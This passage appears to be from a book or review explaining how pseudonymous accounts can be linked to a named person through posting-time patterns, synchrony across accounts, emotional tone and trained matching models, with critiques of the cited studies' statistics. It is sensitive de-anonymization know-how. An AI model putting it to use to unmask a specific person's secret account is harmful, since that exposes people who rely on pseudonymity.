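Suppose Nora and a colleague each make ten posts between eight and eleven every evening. Nora writes all of hers during the last few minutes of a football match, most of them less than a minute apart, while the colleague writes one about every 20 minutes. Their timeprints would be the same if the evening were a single period, but the gaps between posts would still distinguish the two accounts.

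To measure the gaps between posts, a program subtracts each time stamp from the next and takes the logarithm of the result. Gaps range from seconds to months, and on a logarithmic scale the difference between one and two minutes counts as much as the difference between one and two hours. The program then smooths the results into a curve that shows how common each length of gap is.

Jeong and Moon (2017), in *Interval Signature*, studied these curves at KAIST, a South Korean university. They compared two curves, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

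distance(P, Q) = √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) ), with M = (P + Q) / 2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Novak and colleagues used to compare vocabularies. Comparing each curve with the average of the two avoids the problem they had with zeros, because the average is above zero wherever either curve is.

Their data came from Wikipedia edits, Twitter, employee emails from the energy company Enron, and me2DAY, a Korean microblogging site that closed in 2014. They took everyone with more than 500 actions and divided each person's history into ten consecutive windows with equal numbers of gaps between actions. A person's windows resembled one another much more than they resembled other people's. On the services with long enough records, this held even for windows more than three years apart and for people who returned after a long silence.

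The gaps between a person's posts seem to reflect more than their daily routine and to provide some information that a timeprint does not. Jeong and Moon could check this on me2DAY because it recorded local time. They found that people's gaps stayed much the same even when their posting hours had changed a great deal.

To test whether the gaps between posts could identify people, researchers had a program decide whether two windows of 100 gaps each came from the same user. The table shows the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the program mistakes two people for one as often as it mistakes one person for two.

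| Data | Consecutive windows | Windows more than a year apart |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 19.9% | 29.4% |
| me2DAY | 12.9% | 22.1% |
| Twitter | 16.7% | 23.7% |
| Enron | 24.4% | 29.2% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. But the program judged one pair at a time, which is much easier than finding a match in a pool of candidates. At the Twitter error rate of 16.7%, a search among 1,000 strangers would produce about 167 false matches and would miss the true one about one time in six. A true match passes this test about five times as often as a stranger does, so a pass gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information. The word "cycling" gave as much in the example of Nora's recumbent.

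Both windows also came from a single account. Jeong and Moon suggest that gaps could help to match people across similar services, but the results for the Russian agency make this doubtful. Tian and Rizoiu found that the agency's accounts posted faster than ordinary accounts on Twitter but at roughly the ordinary pace on Reddit. A classifier that used only the pace of posting reached an AUC of 0.72 on Reddit, well below the 0.92 for hours. When they measured pace relative to what was normal on each site, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Pace probably depends a lot on the site, since someone who mainly replies to others has to wait for them to write. Gaps may therefore be more useful for recognizing someone who returns to the same site under a new name than for linking accounts on different sites.

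### Synchrony

Timeprints and gap curves summarize an account's whole history and mostly ignore dates. To measure synchrony, a program divides the calendar into short periods and counts how many contain posts from both accounts. Suppose Nora's named account is active on 30% of days and her forum account on 20%. If the two were unrelated, both would be active on about 6% of days, or 22 days a year. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce an overlap of 50 days.

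The explanation might just be rhythm, since two strangers who post mainly at weekends will often be active on the same days. Tian and Rizoiu dealt with this problem in a study of 938 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service. They added up the posts of a group of channels in every ten-minute period and measured how much the total varied. Then they shifted each channel's history by a random number of whole weeks and measured the variation again:

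S = variance of the real total / average variance of the shifted totals

When channels post together, their combined post count has higher peaks and longer lulls, so its variance is larger. Shifting a channel's posts by whole weeks keeps a Tuesday morning post on a Tuesday morning but breaks any connection between particular dates. An S of 1 therefore means that the channels post together no more than expected from their weekly rhythms.

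One group of 23 channels, most of which drew on the same sources as Iranian news agencies, had an S of 1.48, while comparison groups averaged 1.11. Each channel posted at an ordinary pace, so the pattern would not have been visible in any single channel. In one-minute periods S was only 1.10, which suggests the channels were reacting to the same news, not that software was posting to all of them at once.

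Shared news is the main source of error here. In the hours after Iran's missile attack of 13 April 2024, the group posted at up to 13.5 times its usual rate. Tian and Rizoiu therefore also checked whether channels coincided more with their own group than with similar channels outside it. The Iranian news channels coincided with outside channels almost as often as with one another. A group of 20 channels that advertised cryptocurrency also had an S of 1.48, but its members coincided mainly with one another, which is harder to attribute to shared news.

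Accounts can also be linked by how closely in time they post about the same subject. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) connects accounts that use the same hashtag and gives the connection less weight the further apart in time they used it. A setting called β controls how quickly the weight falls. At zero, the time gap makes no difference, while at high values only nearly simultaneous posts count. Narayanan and Shmatikov's date-based match between Netflix and IMDb was an early use of this kind of evidence.

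These recent methods look for groups of accounts that act together, but someone with a secret account behaves differently. Nora can't type two posts at once, so her accounts may post within the same minute less often than chance would predict, but on the same day or in the same week more often. If she comments on a cycling race under both names, she might well do so hours apart. A method with settings suited to coordinated campaigns would probably fail to link her accounts.

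Exact posting times reveal much more to someone who has a record of activity on both sites. *Invisible Trails?* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that compares public posting times with the logs of online trackers, which follow a browser from site to site under an anonymous identifier. Such a log could connect Nora's accounts even if she used them at different times of day. The study used simulated logs, so it shows how the attack could work but not how often it would succeed with real ones.

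### Irregular hours, bots and shared accounts

Timing methods assume that an account's posting hours reflect one person's habits and that those habits last. Shift work breaks the second assumption. Suppose Nora starts alternating between day and night shifts, and half of the posts on her named account now follow C's timeprint. The account's timeprint becomes (0.225, 0.25, 0.125, 0.40). If her forum posts all date from before the change, the distance between her two accounts rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and every stranger within 0.15 of the forum account now ranks ahead of her.

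Travel matters far less for an account with a year of posts than for one with only a few weeks. Two weeks abroad is about 4% of a year, so if Nora posts at her usual rate, the trip can change the distance by at most about 0.04. Travel can also help a program that measures synchrony, because the posting hours of both accounts may shift on the same day.

Some people use different accounts at different times of day. Nora may post under her own name at lunch and write about her divorce from another account after midnight. The two timeprints would then be evidence against a match. This problem is also hidden in tests that split one account at random.

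Scheduled posts appear at a time the account owner chose in advance, which may be unrelated to when the owner wrote them or was awake. Software that deliberately delays posts would blur the pattern similarly. Bots can post around the clock or at fixed intervals. Jeong and Moon removed listed bots and blocked accounts from their Wikipedia data and suspected spammers from their me2DAY data, so their error rates apply to a cleaner set of accounts than a real search would include.

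They also assumed that each remaining Wikipedia account had a single user, because the site's rules forbid sharing. When a company's day and evening staff share an account, its timeprint is a mixture that may match none of them. Staff schedules can also change. In a set of Chinese state-linked Twitter accounts, Tian and Rizoiu found that the six busiest hours accounted for about 55% of an account's activity up to 2017 and 99% in 2019. Most accounts active in both 2017 and 2019 had become more concentrated, so new accounts do not explain the whole change. New staff, software or instructions might explain it.

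Jeong and Moon found that most abrupt changes in the gaps between posts came from short bursts, for example when people posted during a sports event or typed out song lyrics. People were as likely to leave a bursty pattern as to enter one. Gaps were also less stable just after someone joined a service and just before they left. A pseudonymous account that someone opens during a divorce and abandons a few months later may cover little besides those two periods.

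## Emotional tone, and tests that compare the three signals

Two accounts can share topics and posting hours even when their owners hold opposing views. Suppose Nora and a neighbour both write about the local football club on Saturday evenings, but Nora supports the club and the neighbour supports its rival. A program that compares only topics and times would rate their accounts as similar. Comparing emotional tone, the feelings a text expresses, might tell them apart.

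### How software scores tone

The simplest method of measuring emotional tone uses a list of words that people have rated. Martins, Almeida and colleagues used one such list, EmoLex, in *A sentiment analysis approach to increase authorship identification*. EmoLex marks words as positive or negative and links them to eight basic emotions. For example, "wonderful" is positive and linked to joy, surprise and trust, while "hate" is negative and linked to anger, disgust, fear and sadness. A program adds up the marks, so "Wonderful ride, but I hate this headwind" gets one positive and one negative. The list doesn't account for context, so "punch" counts as angry even in a recipe for fruit punch.

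Other lists rate words on scales. *Enhancing Authorship Attribution* (Berens, 2025) uses ratings of almost 14,000 English words for valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the reader feels).

VADER, a program designed for social media, combines a word list with rules, such as one that "not" reverses the meaning of the word after it. It reports how positive, negative and neutral a text is, plus a compound score from −1 to 1. A post is commonly classed as positive if its compound score is 0.05 or above, negative if it is −0.05 or below, and neutral in between.

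Neural networks instead learn to classify tone from labelled examples. *The Significance of User Characteristics for Reposting Prediction on X* (2025) used both approaches, taking overall tone from VADER and using a neural network to estimate the probability that a post expressed each of several emotions. Large language models can also classify tone, and *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) traces part of this ability to a single positive–negative direction in their internal activity. Removing that direction made three models worse at classifying tone, while removing random directions of the same size did not. Sarcasm remains a problem for simpler programs, which are likely to score "Lovely, another three-hour meeting" as positive.

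### Averages and attitudes

To compare accounts, a program needs to summarize many posts. It can average their scores, as *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) did with the VADER scores of all of a user's comments. But someone who swings between delight and fury can have the same average as someone who is always mild. Averages also cover a narrow range. Among the eight public figures whose Facebook posts Martins and colleagues studied, the average positive score ran from 0.25 to 0.37 and the average negative score from 0.06 to 0.17. In a pool of 100,000 accounts, thousands would probably fit any one of these profiles.

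Tying tone to a topic gives more detail, because "loves this team" and "hates this team" become different features. Islam did this one sentence at a time. In "The Titanic was interesting but lengthy", the program takes "Titanic" as the topic, discards words such as "was", and passes "interesting" and "lengthy" to VADER. It uses the resulting score as the writer's attitude to the topic.

The more unusual an attitude is, the more it helps link accounts. Suppose 80% of the accounts that mention Nora's club mostly praise it. Praise for the club then adds only −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.3 bits, to the evidence from the topic. If Nora followed the club only to complain about it, her attitude would add about 2.3 bits, as much as the word "cycling" did in the earlier example.

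### Why one person's tone changes

An attitude can link two accounts only if it appears in both. Nora insults the hospital's management on the forum every week, but she is unlikely to do so on her named account because it lists her employer. A program that compared attitudes to the hospital across the two accounts would count the difference as evidence against the true match.

People seem to present themselves differently on different sites. *VIKI* (2025) compared the personality traits that technology workers displayed on LinkedIn and X. One user scored 4.1 for agreeableness on LinkedIn and 2.9 on X. The researchers sorted users into two groups by how much their displayed personalities changed, and in both groups the average change in neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotion, was more than one point. These scores measure personality rather than tone, but tone is likely to change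 with them.

The emotional tone of posts can also depend on their audience. *Feeds Don't Tell the Whole Story* (2026) compared the online and offline emotions of 105 people, with help from 393 of their acquaintances, and found a systematic gap. The researchers think it arises because people choose images that look happy or socially desirable. *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (2024) likewise warns that people online may perform for an audience, and that posts reveal only expressed emotions, not felt ones. This doesn't hinder account linkage if people perform the same way everywhere. Someone who is consistently cheerful on two sites is easier to match, whatever they feel, but matching becomes harder if they perform differently for colleagues and for strangers.

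Events can also change the tone of many people's posts at once. If Nora's club loses a final, both of her accounts may turn gloomy that evening, but so will those of thousands of other supporters. *Interplay between Emotional Dynamics and Network Structure on the Social Media Vent* (2026) studied a site where users label the emotion of each post, which avoids errors by tone software. The emotions in people's posts were associated with those in posts they could have seen shortly before. The researchers could not tell whether people had caught one another's moods, reacted to the same events, or had lasting emotional habits and followed people like themselves. Lasting habits would help a program match accounts, but shared events and contagious moods would make strangers look alike.

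### Words and times on Twitter and Facebook

Vosoughi and colleagues tested words and posting times on the same people, so the two can be compared, but they did not measure tone. They found their 5,612 people through Google Plus, a now-closed social network where users could list their other accounts. They collected posts from February 2014 to February 2015 and dropped anyone with fewer than 20 posts on either site. The remaining people averaged 1,535 tweets and 155 Facebook posts.

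Their best method, the confusion model, is based on a guessing game. Imagine all the posts from all the accounts joined into one long text with the authors' names removed. A player picks a word at random and guesses who wrote it, choosing each account with a probability equal to its share of all the uses of that word. If the player often mistakes account U₁ for account U₂, the two accounts tend to use the same distinctive words. The model calculates

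S = Σ p(w) × p(U₁ | w) × p(U₂ | w) / ( p(U₁) × p(U₂) )

Here p(w) is the share of the whole text that consists of word w, p(U₁ | w) is the share of that word's uses that come from U₁, and p(U₁) is the share of the whole text that U₁ wrote. Without the division, accounts that post a lot would get high scores with every other account. The paper describes the division in its prose but omits it from the printed formula. The final similarity score is S × log S.

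By the rules of probability, the same sum can be written as

S = Σ p(w | U₁) × p(w | U₂) / p(w)

where p(w | U₁) is the share of U₁'s own text that consists of w. In this form it is easier to see why rare words matter. In the earlier example, "recumbent" made up 4 of every 1,000 words in Nora's forum account and 6 of every 1,000 in her named account. If it makes up one word in a million overall, it adds 0.004 × 0.006 / 0.000001, or 24, to S. If "cycling" makes up one word in 1,000 overall, it adds only 0.03, and for the stranger who writes about ordinary cycling it adds 0.12. Vosoughi and colleagues smoothed their probabilities, which would make the figure for "recumbent" less extreme. An account whose vocabulary is exactly average has an S of 1 with every other account.

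To use the same method on posting times, they made up 74 words to represent them: 12 for the months, 31 for the days of the month, 7 for the days of the week and 24 for the hours. A post at 2 a.m. on Friday 5 August becomes four words, meaning "August", "5th", "Friday" and "2 a.m.". For the combined test, they added these words to the ordinary text. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of each method.

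| Method | Words | Times | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 8% | 2% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 3% | 11% |
| TF-IDF with cosine similarity | 21% | 7% | 26% |
| Confusion model | 27% | 10% | 31% |

Perplexity measures how badly one account's word frequencies predict the other account's text.

Adding posting times to words raised accuracy by three to five percentage points with every method. The sampling error on the 31% figure is about 1.2 points either way, so the gain is unlikely to be luck, and posting times seem to provide some information that words do not. The combined confusion model also ranked the true match among its first 281 candidates, the top 5%, for 69% of people. That would give an investigator a shortlist to check by other means.

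On boards.ie, where both halves of each pair came from a single account, matching by posting time was 70.6% accurate and beat matching by writing style. Between Twitter and Facebook, posting time identified only 10% of people, far fewer than words did. Some of those matches may have depended on dates as well as daily habits, because both accounts covered the same year. Some people may also have posted the same message on both sites at once. Such copies would make both words and times easier to match, and Vosoughi and colleagues do not mention removing them.

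They also compared the combined model with three people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. For each of 100 accounts, each judge tried to pick the owner's other account from a list of ten. The judges got 49%, 63% and 69% right, while the model got 86%. The judges could explore the public accounts freely, so they could presumably see names and photographs that the model did not use. Their low scores may reflect how little time they spent on each account, and a determined investigator might do much better.

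### Topics, periods and tone on Disqus and Twitter

Islam set out to add emotional tone to topics and posting time as a signal for linking accounts. The thesis is dated September 2017 and appeared online in 2024. Its data come from Disqus, which runs comment sections for other websites. A search of about 250,000 Disqus profiles found 4,331 that linked to a Twitter account, and 2,525 of these account pairs had at least 20 posts on each site.

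Most of the tests used only 50 of the pairs. The first method compared how often each topic came up in two accounts' whole histories. The second divided the histories into overlapping time windows and compared topics within each window. The third took the second method's ten best candidates and ranked them again by tone. The table gives ranges because Islam tried several window lengths and amounts of overlap.

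| Method | Window length | True matches ranked first | True matches in the top 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | none | 26 | 45 | 3.40 |
| Topics | 180 days | 22 | 46 | 3.56 |
| Topics | 1 year | 22–25 | 46 | 3.42–3.54 |
| Topics | 2 years | 23–25 | 46 | 3.42–3.54 |
| Topics | 4 years | 28 | 47 | 3.06 |
| Topics, then tone | 1 or 2 years | 15–16 | 46 | 4.34–4.54 |

Islam concluded that time windows made the method slightly better and that tone made it worse. Neither conclusion is secure.

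Only the four-year windows produced more matches than the 26 of 50 found without windows. They produced 28, while the seven settings averaged 24. The 52% reached without windows is well inside the 95% confidence interval for the four-year result, which is about 42% to 69%. Picking the best of seven settings also tends to overstate a method's accuracy. Four years may cover the whole history of many accounts, in which case the windows would change very little.

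The windows record whether two accounts discussed the same topics in the same period, which is a form of synchrony. They don't measure a timeprint, so a person could move every post from morning to midnight without affecting the result much. The thesis gives people's daily routines as a reason for using time, but none of its methods uses the hour of posting.

The drop after adding tone is larger, from 22–25 matches to 15 or 16 at the same settings. Islam blames the program's method of extracting tone, which gave every topic in a sentence the same score. If Nora writes "The recumbent is wonderful but the hospital car park is a disgrace", the program gives both topics the same mixed score.

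That is a real flaw, but the design of the test would probably have caused a drop anyway. The third method uses topics to choose ten candidates, then ranks them by tone score alone. Under those rules, any signal weaker than topic would make the ranking worse, even if it contained useful information. The thesis also describes a weighted average of the two scores, which would be a fairer test, but gives no results for it.

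The tone score contained some information. The true match was among the top ten candidates in 46 cases. Shuffling those ten at random would put it first in about 4.6 cases, whereas the tone score put it first in 15 or 16. It is hard to credit this to tone, though, because the score adds up how often both accounts mention the same topic with the same tone, so two accounts with many topics in common will score high whatever their tone. Islam also tried the tone score on its own and reported that it did very badly, but gave no figures.

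### A scoring formula that runs backwards

There is a further problem with the formula for comparing topics. Islam uses the same S × log S as the confusion model but calculates S differently:

S = Σ P(t | U₁) × P(t | U₂)

P(t | U₁) is the share of U₁'s topic mentions that are of topic t. The formula does not divide by how common the topic is, so a shared interest in recumbents counts no more than an equally frequent shared interest in the news. The formula also makes S very small, with a value of only 0.01 for two accounts that both spread their mentions evenly over the same 100 topics.

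That matters because S × log S rises with S only when S is above 1/e, or about 0.37. Below that, it falls as S rises. With natural logarithms, the two accounts with identical topics score −0.046. If they had only half their topics in common, S would be 0.005 and the score −0.026. As the overlap shrinks further, the score rises towards 0. The thesis treats the highest score as the best match, so the formula as printed would give the highest scores to accounts with no shared interests. For S to exceed 0.37, both accounts would have to devote about 60% of their topic mentions to a single shared subject.

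The confusion model mostly avoids this because its division gives an average account an S of 1. Islam's program put 26 of 50 true matches first, which it could hardly have done if it ranked people backwards. It probably either ranked the lowest scores first or used a different formula from the printed one. Someone trying to repeat the experiment from the thesis alone could not tell which.

### The test on 2,525 pairs

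Islam's largest test used a separate score and no time windows. It treats each topic according to whether it appears in both accounts. If a topic takes up 10% of one account and never appears in the other, it adds 0.10 to the distance between them. If it takes up 10% of one and 20% of the other, it adds the square of the difference, which is only 0.01. The score then adds the average difference in tone across the shared topics:

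distance = 0.75 × topic distance + 0.5 × average tone difference

The program also gives a bonus for topics that come up repeatedly in both accounts, but it has almost no effect. The bonus is the product of the two shares and their squared difference, so in the 10% and 20% example it cancels just 2% of the penalty. When the shares are equal, which should be the best sign of a match, the bonus is zero.

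This score ranked the true match first for 24.2% of the 2,525 people and in the top ten for 47.8%, with an average rank of 158. The sample is large enough to show that the method works far better than guessing, which would be right 0.04% of the time. But the score combines topic and tone, and Islam did not report a run without tone, so the test can't show whether tone helped, hurt or made no difference. The result is also hard to compare with the 31% for Twitter and Facebook, since the sites, people and pool sizes all differ.

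### Isolating tone

A clean test would run the same program on the same accounts with and without tone. Martins and colleagues came close with 2,100 Facebook posts by eight public figures. Accuracy at identifying the author rose from 85% to 88% when they added emotion scores, but they also removed names and common words from the text and switched to a different type of classifier. Either change could explain the gain.

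In many linkage studies, tone is one feature among dozens. *User Identity Linkage in Social Media Using Linguistic and Social Interaction Features* (Chatzakou, Soler-Company and colleagues, 2023), for example, included the share of positive and negative words alongside punctuation, grammar and other measures of writing style. Some programs learn a separate weight for tone. *Profile Matching Across Unstructured Online Social Networks* (Halimi and Ayday, 2017) compared accounts' daily variation in tone. The program gave this variation a weight of about zero in five of six training runs and 0.15 in the sixth. Halimi and Ayday suspected they had too little text, since they used only the last 20 posts from each account. Two accounts with 20 posts each may also have hardly any active days in common.

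The clearest comparison comes from Berens, who trained a program on 800 posts by each of 25 bloggers and then tested whether it could identify who wrote 5,000 other posts. It was right 78% of the time using 154 measures of style and word frequency, and 79% of the time when Berens added average valence, arousal and dominance. Berens repeated the comparison on five divisions of the data with two types of classifier, and accuracy rose in all ten cases, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

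So tone can add a little to a program that already measures style, at least when people write at length on one site. Some of that gain may come from topic, because a post about cake will usually contain more pleasant words than one about a funeral, whoever writes it. The bloggers also had no second account on another site, where a different audience might have changed their tone.

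## Trained models that combine the signals

Berens's result suggests that tone should get only a small weight compared with writing style. A program can learn such weights from enough examples of accounts whose owners are known. Researchers have mostly used two designs. A pair classifier takes two accounts, computes a similarity score for each signal, and learns how much each score should count. A metric-learning model turns each account's posts into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and learns to produce similar embeddings for samples by the same author.

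### How a pair classifier weighs the evidence

A common pair classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ could be the similarities in topic, posting time and tone. The w's are their weights, and b sets how strong the overall evidence must be.

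Suppose the program has learned weights of 8 for topic, 3 for time and 0.5 for tone, with b at −9. Nora's two accounts have similarities of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.40, so z is 1.57 and p is 0.83. A stranger's account has similarities to her forum account of 0.43, 0.60 and 0.80, so z is −3.36 and p is 0.03. The stranger's tone is a much better match, but because tone has a low weight, this adds only 0.2 to z.

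The program finds the weights from pairs of accounts labelled "same person" or "different people". For each pair it calculates a penalty:

penalty = −log p for the same person, −log(1 − p) for different people

A p of 0.83 gets a penalty of 0.19 if the accounts belong to one person and 1.76 if they don't. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty. If two signals mostly repeat each other, the program doesn't give both their full weight. This avoids some double counting between signals, but not within a single signal, such as TF-IDF's separate credit for "saddle" and "puncture".

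### Where, when and what people post

In *Exploiting Innocuous Activity for Correlating Users Across Sites* (2013), Goga, Lei and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on three signals. They collected the email-based ground truth that Almishari, Oguz and Tsudik later used. Their main test in the San Francisco area used 474 people with Flickr and Twitter accounts, 160 with Yelp and Twitter accounts, and a pool of 75,747 Twitter accounts.

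For location, the program grouped map coordinates into 10,000 clusters and compared the share of each account's posts that came from each cluster. For timing, it counted how often a Flickr post and a tweet appeared within one second of each other, rather than comparing timeprints. Such matches usually meant that an app had posted to both sites. For language, it compared single words after removing punctuation, capitalization and the 1,000 most common words, so this signal probably reflected topic more than style.

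The table shows the share of true pairs that each classifier found at a threshold that accepted 1% of the wrong pairs. Yelp reviews had only dates, so the classifiers could not use the timing signal there.

| Signals | Flickr to Twitter | Yelp to Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 13% | |
| Language | 10% | 6% |
| Location | 60% | 44% |
| Location and language | 60% | 42% |
| Location and timing | 70% | |
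| Location, language and timing | 63% | |
| Username | 77% | 7% |
| All four | 88% | |

Location contributed most to the matching. Timing identified few people because few used apps that posted to both sites, but it was very precise for those who did. Everyone with more than four one-second coincidences had their true match ranked first. Adding language to location and timing seemed to make the classifier worse, though the two results' margins of error overlap slightly. Goga and colleagues found that language did help once they accepted more than 10% of the wrong pairs. Logistic regression fits one set of weights to all the pairs, and those weights may not be best for the few pairs with the highest scores.

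The method is less of a threat than these percentages suggest. In a pool of 75,747 accounts, 1% of the wrong candidates is about 757 people, whom someone would have to check by other means. With the best combination of signals, the true Twitter account was among the top 10 candidates for 17% of the Flickr users and among the top 100 for 33%. For the Yelp users, those figures were 1% and 7%. The method also needed posts with locations, which only about 1% of tweets had at the time. Without locations, only the two weakest rows of the table would apply.

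Korayem and Crandall (2013), in *De-Anonymizing Users Across Heterogeneous Social Computing Platforms*, gave a classifier 24 similarity scores for Twitter and Flickr accounts: 16 for time, three for text, four for place and one for shared contacts. They paired accounts that had the same username on both sites and kept 3,538 pairs whose stated hometowns also matched. They estimated that at most 5% of these pairs were wrong. The data covered four months of 2010 and included 108,206 tweets and 589,045 photos.

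Their time scores measured synchrony in periods of a day or an hour. One score was the probability that exactly k periods would have activity on both accounts by chance:

P(k) = C(m, k) × C(N − m, n − k) / C(N, n)

N is the number of periods, m and n are the numbers of periods in which the first and second accounts were active, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two unrelated accounts were each active on three days out of ten, the probability that all three days matched would be 1/120.

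Korayem and Crandall got their best results from a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether two accounts have any contacts in common. Using every score, it found about 20% of the true pairs with a precision of 68%, or 40% of them with a precision of 20%. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible pairs was a true match, so even a precision of 20% is far above chance.

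Shared contacts gave a precision of about 95% but found only 5% of the pairs, because few people had friends with the same usernames on both sites. Time showed a similar pattern. Text alone had a precision of about 40% when it found 10% of the pairs. Place worked best for finding more people, but the test may have favoured it because the researchers had selected people with matching hometowns, and their place scores drew partly on locations that Twitter users had typed in.

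### Adding interests and tone

In *Profile Matching Across Online Social Networks* (2020), Halimi and Ayday extended their 2017 study to more attributes. They compared interests using a topic model built from 15,000 posts, and again compared tone day by day. Other scores covered usernames, locations, gender, profile photos, activity times and profile descriptions.

They trained logistic regression on 1,500 pairs of profiles from the same person and 1,500 pairs from different people. They then tried to match 1,000 profiles on one site with 1,000 on another. Only 500 people had a profile in both sets. The table gives the share of those 500 whom the program matched correctly.

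| Attributes | Twitter and Foursquare | Google+ and Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58.6% | 62% |
| Activity times, profile text, interests and tone | 0.4% | 12% |

Usernames, locations and photos clearly accounted for most of the success. Without them, the program matched two people out of 500 between Twitter and Foursquare. It did better with Google+, where people wrote fuller profiles. Some of the 12% may come from names and places in the profile descriptions, which the program extracted and compared. Halimi and Ayday didn't test interests or tone separately, so it's unclear whether either helped. As in 2017, they thought more posts would help.

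They also reported a recall of 46% for the weaker attributes on Google+ and Twitter. This can't be recall in the usual sense, the share of true pairs found, because the program matched only 12% of them correctly.

The share of true matches in the training data also affects how a classifier's output should be interpreted. Half of the training pairs were true matches, but 1,000 profiles on each side make a million possible pairs, of which only 500 were true matches. If a classifier trained on a balanced set gives Nora's pair a p of 0.83, the corrected probability in such a pool is only about 0.24%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, but reading the 0.83 as a probability of guilt would greatly overstate it.

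### Matching a whole pool at once

Ranking treats each query account separately, so several pseudonymous accounts can end up with the same top candidate. If each person has only one account on each site, at most one of those matches can be right. Halimi and Ayday therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best set of one-to-one matches. It maximises

total = Σ Zᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

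where Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of accounts i and j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the program matches them and 0 if it doesn't. Each account can be in only one match.

In this invented example, Nora and a man called Omar each have one forum account and one named account.

| | Nora's named account | Omar's named account |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's forum account | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Omar's forum account | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Separate rankings would assign both forum accounts to Nora. One-to-one assignment instead chooses the pairing with the higher total. It matches both people correctly, because the correct pairing totals 1.52 and the swapped one 1.15.

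Assignment can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the second forum account belongs to someone outside the pool and scores 0.90 with Nora's named account and 0.30 with Omar's. Matching Nora correctly now gives a total of 1.10, while the swap gives 1.30, so the program assigns Nora's forum account to Omar. Ranking the named accounts separately for each forum account would have matched hers correctly. The one-to-one rule also fails when someone has two accounts on the same site.

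For this reason, Halimi and Ayday accepted only matches above a similarity threshold. With all the attributes, precision was 79% for Twitter and Foursquare and 88% for Google+ and Twitter. Ordinary pair classifiers had a precision close to zero on the same test profiles. Much of that gap probably comes from the assignment rule. A classifier that wrongly accepts 1% of a million pairs produces about 10,000 false matches, while one-to-one assignment can't produce more than 1,000 matches. The ordinary classifiers also used fewer attributes, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of assignment. Halimi and Ayday's method still performed better when they gave the other classifiers a threshold too.

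Assignment is of little help in looking for one person unless the searcher also collects many other people's accounts on both sites. Those accounts help only by being matched to candidates that might otherwise be mistaken for the target's.

### Learning an embedding from account histories

Pair classifiers need ground truth, which is scarce, and their designers must decide in advance how to measure each similarity. Metric learning avoids both problems. Any account with a long history can provide training examples, because two samples of its posts presumably have the same author, and the model learns which features of the samples to compare.

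A simple objective for metric learning is the triplet loss. Each training example has three samples of posts: an anchor, a positive by the same author and a negative by someone else. The penalty is

loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2, the positive is 0.5 away from the anchor and the negative is 0.6 away. The loss is 0.1, so training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative further away. Once the negative is at least 0.7 away, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing more from that example.

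Andrews and Bishop (2019), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Social Media Users*, used a different objective on Reddit. Their model turned an "episode" of 16 posts into 512 numbers. For each post, it used the hour, the subreddit (the topic-based community where the post appeared) and the first 32 pieces of text, each a word or part of one. During training, the model had to pick the author of each episode from 120,601 people. Each author had a direction in the embedding space, and the model used the angle θ between the episode and each direction:

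P(author y) = e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j) )

The sum covers all the other authors, and s is a fixed scale. The margin m adds about 29 degrees to the angle with the true author, so an episode must lie much closer to its own author's direction than to anyone else's for the loss to be low. After training, the researchers discarded the list of authors and kept the part that produces embeddings, so they could apply it to new people.

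Each test query was an episode from the first half of September 2016, and the model had to find the same person's episode from the second half of the month among 111,396 candidates. Top-1 accuracy was 44% with all signals and 41% without the hour of posting. Text alone reached 15%, as did subreddits alone. The two seem to provide quite different information, since they did much better together than separately. TF-IDF on words reached about 5%. Replacing the margin objective with a plain one cut the full model's accuracy to 31%, so the training objective can matter more than an extra signal.

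The results on Twitter were much weaker. Among 169,663 candidates, top-1 accuracy was 7.7% with text alone and 7.8% with text and time. The researchers had only about 1% of all tweets, and two months separated the queries from the candidates. Twitter also has no equivalent of subreddits. Nora's microblog has no forum sections either, so an observer could not use them to compare her two accounts.

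Most of these tests matched two parts of one account. Andrews and Bishop also tried their text-only model on separate Wikipedia accounts that other editors suspected of having the same owner. After some further training, it judged 72% of 54 pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 60% to 84%. The labels were also the Wikipedia community's judgements, not confirmed identities.

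### More accounts and samples of different lengths

Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, switched to the triplet loss because it doesn't need more computing resources as the number of authors grows. This let them train on 300 million Reddit posts by a million people. Each training sample had 1 to 16 posts, so that the model could compare a long history with a new account. They repeated Andrews and Bishop's test with the same 111,396 candidates. The table shows how often the true match was among the top eight.

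| Information used | 2019 model | 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 29% | 51% |
| Subreddits | 30% | |
| Text and hour | | 59% |
| Text and subreddits | 61% | |
| Text, subreddits and hour | 65% | 76% |

In the 2021 model, adding the posting hour to text gained eight percentage points, and adding subreddits gained another 17. In the 2019 model, adding the hour to text and subreddits gained only four points. The hour and the subreddits may provide some of the same information, if communities in different countries are busy at different times. Khan and colleagues attributed their overall improvement mainly to the larger training set.

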